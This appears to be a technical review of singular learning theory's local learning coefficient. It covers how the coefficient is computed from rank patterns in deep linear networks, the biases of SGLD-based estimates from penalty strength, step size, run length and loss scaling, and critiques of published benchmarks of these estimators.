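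With n = 10,000 samples, the difference between an LLC of 2 and one of 3/2 shifts the posterior odds by a factor of about 100 towards the fits with the lower LLC, ignoring constants. The difference can be hard to measure. If A = 0 and the smallest singular value of B is 0.01, the nearest point with LLC 3/2 is 0.01 away, so a ball that isolates the value 2 must have a radius below 0.01 (own calculations).

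### Reading the LLC from ranks

With more matrices, the surfaces become too numerous to find by inspection. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi organise them by rank.

The calculation starts by changing the basis of every layer, including the input and output layers. Given an invertible matrix Pᵢ for each layer, each weight matrix Wᵢ becomes PᵢWᵢPᵢ₋₁⁻¹. The matrices for the hidden layers cancel in the product. The two outer ones change the coordinates of the inputs and outputs, which changes the true map but not its rank. The LLC stays the same because these changes alter volumes and losses near a point only by bounded factors. It is therefore enough to find one LLC for each orbit, which is a set of weights connected by such changes. For given widths, there are only finitely many orbits.

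Two sets of weights belong to the same orbit exactly when they have the same rank pattern. The rank pattern lists the rank of every partial product, meaning the product of one or more consecutive weight matrices. For two matrices A and B, these are the ranks of A, B and AB. For N matrices there are N(N + 1)/2 ranks.

One pattern lies above another if none of its ranks is smaller. A small change to the weights can raise a rank but cannot lower it, so only orbits with higher patterns can come arbitrarily close to a given point. A theorem from 1980 adds the converse: every orbit with a higher pattern does come arbitrarily close. If one holds the rank of the full product at r, the patterns with nothing above them correspond to the surfaces of perfect fits. (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's corollary has "minimal" where their own definition of the order requires "maximal".)

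The codimension of an orbit also follows from its ranks. Write r_ij for the rank of the partial product from layer i to layer j, r_ii for the width of layer i, and zero for any rank whose index falls outside the network. The number

m_ij = r_ij − r_{i,j+1} − r_{i−1,j} + r_{i−1,j+1}

counts the independent directions that first appear at layer i and last survive at layer j. No m_ij can be negative, which rules out some combinations of ranks. Each direction occupies a stretch of layers. The codimension is the number of pairs of stretches in which the second starts later and ends later than the first, with no layer missing between them. For a rank-one pair of 2 × 2 matrices, the stretches are layer 0, layers 0–1, layers 1–2 and layer 2. Three pairs qualify: 0 with 1–2, 0–1 with 1–2, and 0–1 with 2. This agrees with the codimension of 3 found above.

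Hitchcock and Hoogland compute the LLC at a point by listing the maximal patterns at or above the point's own pattern, with the rank of the full product fixed at r. They take the smallest codimension among these patterns, add r(2d − r) for fixing one particular map of rank r, and halve the result. They state this as a theorem, without proof, for networks whose widths all equal d. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi had established the rule that the coefficient is half the codimension only for the minimum over all optima, where they could compare it with Aoyagi's formula, but they wrote that they expected it to hold at every optimum. For two matrices and a zero map, the local rule follows from Aoyagi and Watanabe's 2005 formula, because near any perfect fit the loss splits into quadratic terms and the loss of a smaller network whose target is zero (own derivation).

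For equal widths the rule becomes much simpler. Suppose matrix i removes eᵢ dimensions and the eᵢ add up to d − r. Every maximal pattern comes from one such division of the work. It lies at or above the pattern of given weights if, for every run of consecutive matrices, the eᵢ add up to no more than d minus the rank of their actual product. Then

LLC = r(2d − r)/2 + [(d − r)² + e₁² + … + e_N²]/4,

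where one chooses the permitted eᵢ that make the result smallest (own derivation from Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's argument). The learning coefficient corresponds to an even division. Weights whose ranks rule out an even division have a larger LLC.

For two 100 × 100 matrices and a zero map, the LLC is 3750 as long as neither matrix has rank above 50. If one has rank 70, the other can have rank at most 30, and the LLC is 3950. If one has rank 90, the LLC is 4550. If one is invertible, the other must be zero, and the LLC is 5000, the same as for a network with a single weight matrix. With more matrices, the LLC reaches d²/2 when all but one are invertible, whatever the depth. For ten 100 × 100 matrices and a zero map, equally good weights have LLCs from 2750 to 5000 (own calculation).

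The ranks of the individual matrices do not always determine the coefficient. Each of the two rows in the table describes three diagonal 3 × 3 matrices whose product is zero. In both cases, the first matrix has rank 1 and the other two have rank 2 (own calculation).

| Diagonal of W₁ | Diagonal of W₂ | Diagonal of W₃ | Rank of W₃W₂ | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
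| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 |

In the first row, W₂ and W₃ remove the same direction, so W₃W₂ still has rank 2. Near these weights, W₂ and W₃ together can remove at most one dimension, so W₁ must remove at least two. In the second row, W₂ and W₃ remove different directions, so each of the three matrices can remove one dimension.

When the widths differ, their order affects the LLC at individual points. Networks with widths 2, 3, 2 and 2, 2, 3 have the same λ for a zero map, but Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi find that the perfect fits form two surfaces in the first, both of codimension 4, and three in the second, of codimensions 4, 4 and 6. Every perfect fit in the first has LLC 2, but fits in the second with W₂ = 0 and W₁ invertible have LLC 3 (own calculation). Terpai (2026), in *A note on numerical symmetry of the product-zero variety*, has since given an elementary proof, which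 Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi lacked, that reordering the widths does not change the number or codimension of the largest surfaces. Koncki and Rimányi describe those surfaces explicitly for any widths. Their description is enough to find λ, but not the LLC at weights that lie only on a smaller surface.

### Special and generic optima

Hitchcock and Hoogland use these results to generate optima whose LLC they know. They distinguish two kinds.

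A special optimum is one of the most degenerate optima, where every partial product has rank r, the lowest value possible when the full product has rank r. One can be constructed by giving each matrix r ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then applying a random change of basis. In the 2 × 2 example with a zero map, the only special optimum is A = B = 0. The LLC at a special optimum equals the learning coefficient, so Aoyagi's formula gives it directly.

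For a generic optimum, Hitchcock and Hoogland draw a separate rank between 1 and d for each matrix, place that many ones in shuffled positions, and redraw all the matrices if their product is zero. They then change basis in the same way and calculate the LLC from the rank pattern. This procedure can produce a point where surfaces meet, or even a special optimum, so "generic" does not have its usual geometric meaning of typical of a whole surface. On average, generic optima are less degenerate than special ones.

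An optimum can have the minimal LLC without being special. The rank-one pairs in the 2 × 2 example have the same LLC as A = B = 0, but the loss around them has a quite different shape, with three quadratic directions and five flat ones. The LLC therefore only partly describes what a sampler has to explore, and Hitchcock and Hoogland found that samplers make different errors at the two kinds of optimum. Aoyagi's formula gives a multiplicity of 1 whenever the number of matrices divides d − r, as in the 2 × 2 example, so Hitchcock and Hoogland's statement that special optima have a multiplicity above one does not always hold.

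Their generic networks have at most about 10,000 parameters, because the number of maximal patterns grows quickly. For example, five 50 × 50 matrices with product zero have 316,251 maximal patterns. Minimising over the eᵢ directly would avoid listing the patterns and might allow larger tests (own calculation).

Knowing the LLC at the chosen point removes an ambiguity in earlier tests. Lau and colleagues generated weights at random and compared each estimate with Aoyagi's minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that this minimum is only a lower bound on the correct value at those weights, so an estimate above it may be accurate. Lakkapragada's linear networks avoid this ambiguity if training recovers the true map, because all perfect fits have the same LLC when the hidden width equals the true rank. The same holds at any depth if the narrowest layer's width equals the true rank, because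 the derivative of the product of the weight matrices then has the largest possible rank at every perfect fit, as *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* shows.

### Where half the codimension is only an upper bound

In any model with a smooth loss, the LLC is at most half the codimension of the set of optima near the point. The excess loss is zero on that set and never negative, so it rises at most quadratically with distance from it. All points within a distance proportional to √ε therefore have an excess loss below ε. The volume of this layer is proportional to ε raised to half the codimension. The full region with excess loss below ε contains the layer, so its volume cannot shrink faster than that as ε decreases.

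The volume of low-loss weights can shrink more slowly if the loss rises more slowly, as w₁²w₂⁴ does along the axis w₂ = 0. Linear networks also have points where the loss has no quadratic terms, such as A = B = 0. But the largest surface passes through A = B = 0, and at its typical points the loss rises quadratically in every direction off the surface. Those typical points determine the LLC. No point on the axis w₂ = 0 has this quadratic rise.

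The table compares the bound with the known values for losses from singular learning theory's standard examples (own calculation of the codimensions).

| Model or loss | Codimension | Half the codimension | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular model with p parameters | p | p/2 | p/2 |
| Two 100 × 100 matrices, zero map | 7500 | 3750 | 3750 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Normal model with mean μ³, true mean 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
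| Watanabe's three-parameter network, (ab + c)² + a²b⁴ | 2 | 1 | 3/4 |

Even in a tiny nonlinear network, λ can fall below the bound of half the codimension, and the gap can be large. For the five-layer network with a squaring activation that Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues solved, λ is 3/124, while half the codimension is at least 1/2.

Outside linear networks, counting dimensions therefore isn't a reliable way to get λ, and a lower LLC doesn't mean the same thing. If the LLC differs by 1/2 between two perfect fits of one linear network, the larger surface through one point has one more dimension than the larger surface through the other. In a nonlinear network, the LLC can fall without the weights gaining a new direction to move freely in, because the loss has become flatter in a direction where it still rises.

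A procedure that always returned half the codimension would give the exact coefficient for every linear network and for polynomial regression, but twice the correct value for w₁²w₂⁴. Testing whether an estimator handles losses that rise more slowly than quadratically along a whole surface therefore requires other models with known coefficients, such as the small polynomial losses in the table.

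## Estimating the coefficient by sampling, and the errors built in

The free-energy expansion contains the learning coefficient, so one could in principle measure λ by rearranging it. Leaving out the smaller terms gives

λ ≈ (F_n − n L_n(w*))/log n.

Lau and colleagues call the local version of this formula the idealised estimator. It is impractical for a large network because F_n is the logarithm of an integral over all the weights near w*. Watanabe found a way to replace the integral with an average loss, which a computer can approximate by sampling.

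### From an integral to an average loss

The first step is to flatten the posterior. Multiply the log-likelihood by an inverse temperature β and define

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβ L_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior. Then F(0) = 0 and F(1) = F_n, and the derivative of F at β is the average of n L_n(w) over the flattened posterior. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) gives the next step in one line. By the mean value theorem, F_n equals this average at some β between 0 and 1. Watanabe proves that only one β has this property and that it approaches 1/log n as n grows.

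A rough calculation shows where 1/log n comes from. The flattened posterior behaves much like an ordinary posterior from nβ samples, so F(β) is approximately nβ L_n(w₀) + λ log(nβ), and its derivative is n L_n(w₀) + λ/β. This equals n L_n(w₀) + λ log n when β = 1/log n. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) likewise treats Watanabe's criterion as the derivative of the flattened free energy at this β. Solving for λ gives the estimator:

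λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The exact value of β isn't critical. In the version of the theorem that Hitchcock and Hoogland state, any fixed multiple of 1/log n works in the limit.

The rough calculation leaves out the multiplicity m, which can matter a lot at realistic sample sizes. For the loss w₁²w₂² on [−1, 1]², λ is 1/2 and m is 2, but the formula gives 0.343 at n = 500 and 0.424 at n = 1,000,000, even with a perfect sampler and no noise in the data (own calculation).

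To stay near one optimum, Lau and colleagues take the average over a density proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The quadratic penalty replaces the small ball in the definition of the LLC. Lau and colleagues note that Watanabe's proofs extend to the penalised free energy, but only conjecture that its coefficient equals the LLC, under conditions on γ that they do not specify. Some condition is necessary because the Gaussian factor never reaches zero. If γ stays fixed while n grows, optima that are far from w* and more degenerate eventually dominate the average. If γ grows as fast as nβ, the penalty remains comparable to the loss however large n becomes. A proof would probably need γ to grow faster than log n but more slowly than nβ, and more slowly still where the loss is flatter than quadratic (own reasoning).

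### The sampling procedure

Traditional samplers compute a gradient over the whole dataset at every step. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, uses a small random batch instead, so a step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training. The procedure has five stages:

1. Train the network to an optimum w* and compute L_n(w*).
2. Start at w* and repeat the update w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ g(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε η. Here g(w) is the gradient of the loss on the current batch, ε is the step size, and η is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers.
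3. Record the batch loss at every step. The computation of the gradient already produces it.
4. Discard the early part of the run, called the burn-in. Lau and colleagues, and Hitchcock and Hoogland after them, discard the first 90% in their tests on linear networks.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract L_n(w*), and multiply by n/log n.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies the same estimator to transformer language models, using a variant of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight.

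Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, checked whether small batches spoil the estimate. They took a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 units, and compared SGLD in batches of 32 with a full-gradient sampler that also corrects its discretisation errors. The estimates nearly coincided for datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples. This is good evidence that batch noise did little harm there. But both samplers started at the same weights and used the same step size, so if the runs were too short, both estimates would be too low by similar amounts. (Their printed formula multiplies by 1/β where β belongs. Anyone who copied it would overestimate λ by a factor of (log n)², or about 39 at n = 500.)

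### What the penalty removes

For a quadratic loss, one can calculate every stage of the estimate exactly. The formulas in this part and the next are textbook results about Gaussian distributions and Langevin sampling, applied to the LLC estimator.

Take one direction in which the excess loss is hx²/2, where x is the distance from w* and h is the curvature. The penalised density is Gaussian with variance 1/κ, where κ = nβh + γ. The average excess loss is therefore h/(2κ). Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

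λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh/(nβh + γ).

Each curved direction should contribute 1/2, but it contributes less because the penalty also confines the sampler. In each direction, the average penalty and the average of nβ times the excess loss always add up to 1/2, and the estimator counts only the loss term. The contribution falls to 1/4 when h = γ/(nβ). The table gives contributions for γ = 1.

| n | nβ | h = 1 | h = 0.01 | h = 0.0001 |
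|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80.5 | 0.494 | 0.223 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 1,086 | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.049 |
| 1,000,000 | 72,382 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.439 |

A model with exactly these three directions is regular, with λ = 1.5. At n = 500 the ideal estimator returns 0.72, even though the sampling and the theory are both correct. Someone who didn't know the curvatures could easily mistake the model for a singular one with one or two flat directions.

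Repeating the estimate with a smaller γ helps to separate the two cases. A truly flat direction still contributes nothing, whereas with γ = 0.01 the direction with h = 0.0001 contributes 0.223 instead of 0.004. But the sampler then typically moves more than 7 units in that direction instead of 1, and in a neural network the loss may no longer be quadratic at that distance.

The penalty also lowers the estimate at singular points, though not always by much. For the normal model with mean μ³ and true mean 0, the ideal estimator gives about 0.152 instead of 0.167 at n = 500 and γ = 1, if we ignore noise in the data (own calculation).

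### Step size and chain length

SGLD moves in discrete steps, which adds two errors even when the gradient is exact. In a direction with stiffness κ, each update multiplies x by 1 − εκ/2 and adds noise of variance ε. The variance of x settles at

(1/κ) × 1/(1 − εκ/4)

instead of 1/κ. Large steps therefore raise the estimate, most of all in the steepest directions. At εκ = 4 the sampler overshoots so far that the variance no longer settles, and the run diverges.

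The second error comes from starting the sampler at the optimum, where the excess loss is zero. When εκ is small, the variance after t steps has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−εκt) of its final value. Short runs therefore make the estimate too low, and the shortfall is largest in directions with little curvature.

The next table combines the errors for n = 500, penalty γ = 1 and step size ε = 0.001, using the loss at the final step. Lakkapragada lists the same penalty and step size for the polynomial experiment, with a chain of 2,000 steps.

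| Curvature h | Correct contribution | Ideal estimator | SGLD, step 200 | SGLD, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.500 | diverges | diverges |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.068 | 0.217 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

In a model with the last four directions, λ is 2. The ideal estimator gives 1.22, and SGLD gives 1.35 after 2,000 steps. SGLD is closer to the true value only because it overestimates the contribution of the steepest direction.

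Burn-in matters for the same reason as chain length. In the direction with h = 0.01, the average over all 2,000 steps would be 73% of the ideal value, while the value at the final step is 97% of it.

For nearly flat directions, stopping after t steps has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(εt) to γ (own calculation). With 2,000 steps of size 0.001, this extra penalty is 0.5. Lau and colleagues used 50,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸ for their largest linear networks, which gives a penalty of 1,000, compared with their γ of 1. As far as the quadratic approximation holds, the length of the run limited the sampler's exploration there, and γ hardly mattered. With n = 1,000,000, the cutoff lies at a curvature of about 0.014. The cutoff may have caused little error because these networks had inputs between −10 and 10, which produce large curvatures. On data with smaller inputs, the same settings could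 make the estimate of λ much too low.

The practical advice of Lau and colleagues fits these formulas. They consider the step size the most important setting and recommend lengthening the run until the recorded loss stops rising, since even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate. To detect steps that are too large, they calculate how often a sampler with an accept-or-reject check would have accepted the moves, aiming for 90–95%. They say to increase the step size when acceptance is below this range, but that must be a slip, because low acceptance means the steps are already too large.

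The sampler uses the same step size in every direction. The steepest direction limits how large the step can be, and the flattest direction that still matters then determines how many steps are needed. Variants with a separate step size for each weight reduce this problem, but a network's steep and flat directions may not line up with individual weights.

Settings that suit one network can also fail on another. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for a small network after calibrating the sampler on it. With settings chosen for a different network, the estimate was 157 ± 57. Restricting the sampler to the weights of a single inactive unit gave a negative estimate that no setting corrected. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that convergence is hard to judge when the correct coefficient is unknown.

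Estimating the gradient from batches adds a further error. For regression with noise of variance 1, it increases the variance of the noise in each sampling step by a fraction ε(nβ)²h/(4m), where m here is the batch size. With n = 500, h = 1, ε = 0.001 and m = 32, the increase is about 5% (own calculation).

### Optima that training did not reach

The estimator assumes that w* is a minimum. If training stopped early, the sampler can find weights with a lower loss than L_n(w*), and the estimate may turn negative. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, solves the extreme case of a loss that is a pure slope with gradient g. In the notation used here, the result is

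λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

At n = 500 and γ = 1, a gradient of length 0.01 gives −0.65.

When the loss is quadratic and much stronger than the penalty, stopping training at an excess loss of Δ lowers the estimate by about nβΔ (own calculation). For Δ = 0.001, the estimate drops by 0.08 at n = 500 and by 72 at n = 1,000,000. More data reduces the effect of the penalty but makes the estimate far more sensitive to incomplete training.

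When estimates turn negative, Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, a shorter run or a larger γ, though they warn that each has drawbacks. All three keep the sampler from reaching the lower loss, so the estimate can become positive and still be wrong, whereas training the model for longer addresses the cause.

Another estimator, which Imai proposed in 2019 and Cai builds on, avoids the baseline L_n(w*). It uses the variance of the loss instead of its average excess, and multiplies that variance by (nβ)². For a pure slope it gives the same number as the formula above but with a positive sign, so comparing the two estimators can reveal that w* is not a minimum. The variance version is more sensitive to the penalty because the factor nβh/(nβh + γ) is squared. At n = 500 and γ = 1, a direction with h = 0.01 contributes 0.099 instead of 0.223 (own calculation). Batch noise inflates the estimate.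 Cai measures this noise by evaluating the same weights on several batches, then subtracts it. After 40 epochs of training on handwritten digits, the correction removed 77.5% of the raw variance.

### Using the training data twice

In practice w* minimises the loss on the same samples that the estimator uses, and Lau and colleagues worried that this would bias the estimate. They compared estimates at the true weights of linear networks with estimates at trained weights and saw no adverse effect.

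For a regular model, reusing the data improves the estimate. The flattened posterior centres on the trained weights, where the estimate is exactly p/2 if one ignores the penalty. The sample loss is on average p/(2n) higher at the true weights than at the trained weights, which lowers the expected estimate at the true weights to (p/2)(1 − 1/log n). The shortfall is 16% at n = 500 and still 7% at n = 1,000,000 (own calculation). Lau and colleagues could not have seen this difference in their comparison because they generated the outputs without noise, so the true weights also fit the sample perfectly. For singular models the flattened posterior is not Gaussian, so this calculation does not apply.

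### The baseline and the scale of the loss

The estimate multiplies any error in the baseline loss L_n(w*) by nβ. Lau and colleagues compute this baseline on the full dataset. Hitchcock and Hoogland compute it on the first batch, which saves one pass through the data but is safe only when the outputs contain very little noise. A linear network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has a learning coefficient of at most 5,000. If the noise in each output has variance 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the random error in a baseline from a batch of 500 would shift the estimate by about 23,000 when n = 1,000,000 (own calculation).

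The scale of the loss also affects the estimate. The theory requires the negative log-likelihood, which for Gaussian noise of variance σ² is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Hitchcock and Hoogland write their loss without the factor 1/(2σ²). Rescaling the loss does not change λ, but it multiplies every curvature and so changes which directions the penalty suppresses. With n = 500, γ = 1 and σ² = 1, a direction with h = 1 contributes 0.494. If the software averages the squared error over 100 outputs instead of taking half the sum, the same direction contributes 0.308 (own calculation). The error is worse if an experimenter mixes scales by sampling with half the squared error but averaging the full squared error, which gives exactly twice the intended estimate.

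### The missing convergence theory

The quadratic formulas describe SGLD near a simple minimum. For linear networks with more than one matrix, no theorem guarantees that SGLD samples from the intended density.

In continuous time, Langevin dynamics has the intended density as its equilibrium under mild conditions, but taking finite steps causes difficulty. Hitchcock and Hoogland find that the standard guarantees all require a limit on how fast the gradient can grow. Many require that, anywhere in parameter space, the gradient change by at most a constant times the distance moved. Others use an auxiliary function with bounded second derivatives, which also allows the gradient to grow at most linearly.

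A linear network with N matrices violates both conditions when N is at least 2. Each entry of the product W is a polynomial of degree N in the weights, and the loss squares these entries, so the loss has degree 2N. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the leading terms cancel with probability zero when the inputs have a continuous distribution. The gradient then has degree 2N − 1, which is linear only for N = 1. The penalty adds only a linear term to the gradient, so the degree stays the same when N is at least 2. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a 2011 theorem that the discretised dynamics diverge whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly.

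A sampling run can fail even on the smallest linear network. With two single-number weights and a target map of zero, the loss is w₁²w₂²/2. The sampler can drift along the axis w₂ = 0 without changing the loss, but the curvature in the w₂ direction is w₁², which grows as the sampler moves away from the origin. With n = 500 and ε = 0.001, the stability limit εκ = 4 lies at w₁ ≈ 7. With γ = 1, this is seven standard deviations of the penalty's Gaussian, and a run of realistic length will almost never reach it. With γ = 0.1, it is just over two standard deviations, and a long run can reach it (own calculation). A sampler can therefore remain stable for thousands of steps even though it would diverge if it ran forever.

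Short, well-confined runs may explain why the estimates in the benchmark tests are often accurate, but nobody has proved this, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call it an open problem. They note that a convergence proof for bounded parameter spaces wouldn't settle it, because their samplers run in an unbounded space with a Gaussian penalty. Watanabe's theorem about the estimator also assumes a bounded space, so neither result covers the experiments. Hitchcock and Hoogland think the central question is which region a chain effectively explores.

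*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) gives a partial answer for small step sizes. It finds that SGLD drifts along the set of minima from less singular regions towards more singular ones, and that the drift becomes extremely strong near the more singular ones. If the same drift occurs in runs of practical length, a chain that starts at a less singular optimum will underestimate the LLC there, and a longer run will increase the error. The theory requires an analytic loss, so it can apply to linear networks and polynomial regression but not to ReLU networks.

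## Sampling tests on linear networks with known answers

No theorem guarantees that SGLD estimates the LLC of a linear network correctly, but researchers can compare its estimates with the exact values from Aoyagi's formula. Two groups have done this on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Their tests show that a sampler can come close to the exact value at this size, but that the result depends heavily on the step size and on which optimum the experimenter picks.

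### The first large tests

When Lau and colleagues proposed their estimator in 2023, they recovered known coefficients only for toy models with two parameters. Furman and Lau tested it on larger models in 2024, comparing its estimates with values from Aoyagi's new formula. The later version of Lau and colleagues' paper reports the same comparison. The table lists the settings for the 545 tests.

| Size class | Layers | Widths | Step size | SGLD steps | Tests |
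|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10K | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100K | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1M | 5–20 | 100–1000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10M | 2–20 | 500–2000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100M | 2–40 | 500–3000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

For each test, Furman and Lau drew the number of layers and every layer's width at random and filled the weight matrices with random numbers. Each matrix then had a 50% chance of losing rank, in which case they drew its new rank uniformly between zero and the maximum. They generated the outputs with the network itself, without noise, so its weights were a perfect fit, and started SGLD there. (They give the variance of the random weights as 1, which can't be right for the larger networks. Five 500 × 500 matrices with such entries would lengthen a typical input about 5.6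 million times, and SGLD would diverge at once, by a calculation made for this report.)

The estimates follow the line of equality when plotted against Aoyagi's values in all six classes. The agreement also held at weights trained with 50,000 steps of gradient descent. Furman and Lau concluded that the estimator, when properly tuned, is reliable for linear networks of up to 100 million parameters.

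The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The main plot has logarithmic axes, and the maximum possible λ ranges from 1,250 in the smallest class to 4.5 million in the largest (own calculation). On such a plot, an error of 25% moves a point by only a tenth of the distance between successive powers of ten. Furman and Lau also plot the relative errors, but they don't give averages. Some chains diverged and produced no estimate. The number of tests also depended on the computing time available, so it is unclear how many of the largest networks failed. Furman and Lau tuned the step size once per class, and their check showed that the chosen step size suited some networks in a class much better than others.

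### How much the wrong reference value matters

Hitchcock and Hoogland criticised these tests for comparing estimates at random optima with Aoyagi's minimum. Furman and Lau knew that the minimum could differ from the correct value but wrote that they expected the two to be close.

For networks with equal widths, the LLC formula for individual optima gives the size of the gap. Each row of the table describes randomly generated 100 × 100 matrices (own calculation).

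| Ranks of the matrices | Rank of the product | Minimum LLC | LLC at these weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 50 | 4687.5 | 5000 | 6.7% |
| 100 and 10 | 10 | 3987.5 | 5000 | 25.4% |
| Five of rank 100, five of rank 50 | 50 | 4437.5 | 4500 | 1.4% |

The gap is large when one matrix loses most of its rank and the others lose none. It is usually small in deep networks, where the loss of rank is spread across several matrices. It is zero when the rank of the product equals the narrowest width. This happens whenever every matrix keeps its full rank, as in at least a quarter of the two-matrix networks.

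The flaw can therefore hide errors as well as create apparent ones. For the matrices of ranks 100 and 10, a correct estimate of 5000 would look 25% too high, and an estimate of 3987.5, which is 20% too low, would look correct. The first tests rule out errors of a factor of two or more across most of the range, but they can't show that the estimates are accurate to within a few percent.

Furman and Lau also used the estimator to track changes in the LLC during training, which depends less on absolute accuracy. They trained linear networks with five inputs and five outputs from very small initial weights. Such a network learns in stages, in which the loss stays nearly constant for a while and then drops as the rank of the learned map rises by one. At each checkpoint they replaced the training outputs with the network's own outputs, so that its current weights fit the data perfectly. The estimated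 LLC rose with each drop in the loss. Each estimate used only 100 SGLD steps of size 10⁻⁶. By the rule for short runs, directions with curvature below about 9 contribute less than half of what they should (own calculation), so the absolute values of these estimates mean little, although the jumps are clear.

### A benchmark with the right answer at each optimum

Hitchcock and Hoogland built their benchmark to remove the mismatch, using special and generic optima whose LLC they know. For special optima, the most degenerate kind, they draw the true rank uniformly between zero and half the width. They then apply a random change of basis to every layer.

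A poorly chosen change of basis would produce weights too large for any sampler to handle. Hitchcock and Hoogland build each change from two random rotations and a stretch by factors between 0.61 and 1.65. Neighbouring changes cancel when the matrices are multiplied, so no partial product stretches any direction by more than a factor of 2.72, however deep the network is (own calculation).

Within each network, all layers have the same width. The class names give only a rough idea of size, as the last column shows (own calculation).

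| Class | Optima | Weight matrices | Width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Both kinds | 2–5 | 5–50 | 50 to 12,500 |
| 100K | Special | 2–10 | 50–500 | 5,000 to 2.5 million |
| 1M | Special | 2–20 | 100–1000 | 20,000 to 20 million |
| 10M | Special | 2–20 | 500–2000 | 500,000 to 80 million |
| 100M | Special | 2–40 | 500–3000 | 500,000 to 360 million |

The benchmark compares plain SGLD with four variants:

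- RMSPropSGLD gives each weight its own step size, which is smaller where recent gradients have been large.
- AdamSGLD adds a push based on running averages of past gradients and their squares.
- SGHMC, short for stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gives the weights momentum and slows them by friction.
- SGNHT, the stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat, also uses momentum but adjusts the friction during the run to keep the sampling temperature steady.

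Hitchcock and Hoogland test each sampler on 100 generated problems with a million samples, batches of 500 and a localisation strength of 1. They run it for 50,000 steps and count only the last 5,000. They run one chain per network because they prefer to use the computing time on more networks. The spread of the results therefore reflects both the randomness of a single chain and real differences in bias between networks. Running several chains on a few of the networks would separate the two.

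The main measure is the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, which is positive when the estimate is too low. Hitchcock and Hoogland average it over the networks at each step size and record its standard deviation and the share of runs that end in numerical failure. They also calculate an order-preservation rate, the share of all pairs of networks in which the one with the larger true LLC also gets the larger estimate. This rate matters because in many applications researchers only need to know whether the LLC has risen or fallen.

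These numbers should be compared with what one could achieve without sampling. At the special optima, λ lies between 0.25d² and 0.47d² for networks of width d, so a guess of d²/3 would be off by at most about a third. Ranking the networks by width alone would put more than 90% of the pairs in the right order in every class (own calculations). An order-preservation rate of 90% therefore does not show that a sampler is good here. A better test of ordering would hold the width fixed and vary only the true rank and the depth.

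In a network of 40 matrices, λ is only 1.3% to 2.2% of half the parameter count (own calculation). A method that just counts parameters would therefore greatly overestimate λ, and a sampler that comes within a few percent of λ must be responding to the degeneracy.

### Step size decides which sampler works

All five samplers reach an average relative error near zero at some step size. For plain SGLD, however, a significant fraction of runs diverge at those step sizes, so the average covers only the remaining runs. Those runs are at the edge of stability, where large steps inflate the contribution of steep directions. This inflation could cancel a shortfall in flat directions and account for part of the apparent accuracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland don't test for this, but repeating the runs with a smaller step size and proportionally more steps would.

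RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD give accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes than the other three samplers, and better combine low average error with low spread. Their advantage is clear in the 1M and 10M classes, narrower in the 100M class and less certain in the 100K class. Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that the best sampler may depend on the size of the problem. In the larger classes, the two adaptive samplers also rank the networks well over a wider range of step sizes. They start to do so at step sizes too small for accurate estimates, so an estimate can be far from λ and still be useful for comparing networks.

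This advantage probably comes partly from the benchmark's design, which gives every network in a class the same step size even though some tolerate larger steps than others. The steepest curvature at a special optimum grows roughly in proportion to the number of matrices, because they can all change the product in the same direction at once. A network with 40 matrices therefore needs a step about 20 times smaller than one with two (own calculation). An adaptive sampler makes much of this adjustment by itself, while SGLD has to be retuned for each network. The difference might be smaller for a researcher who tunes SGLD carefully for a single network. Adaptive samplers should help more when one setting has to work for many networks, or for many checkpoints of one network.

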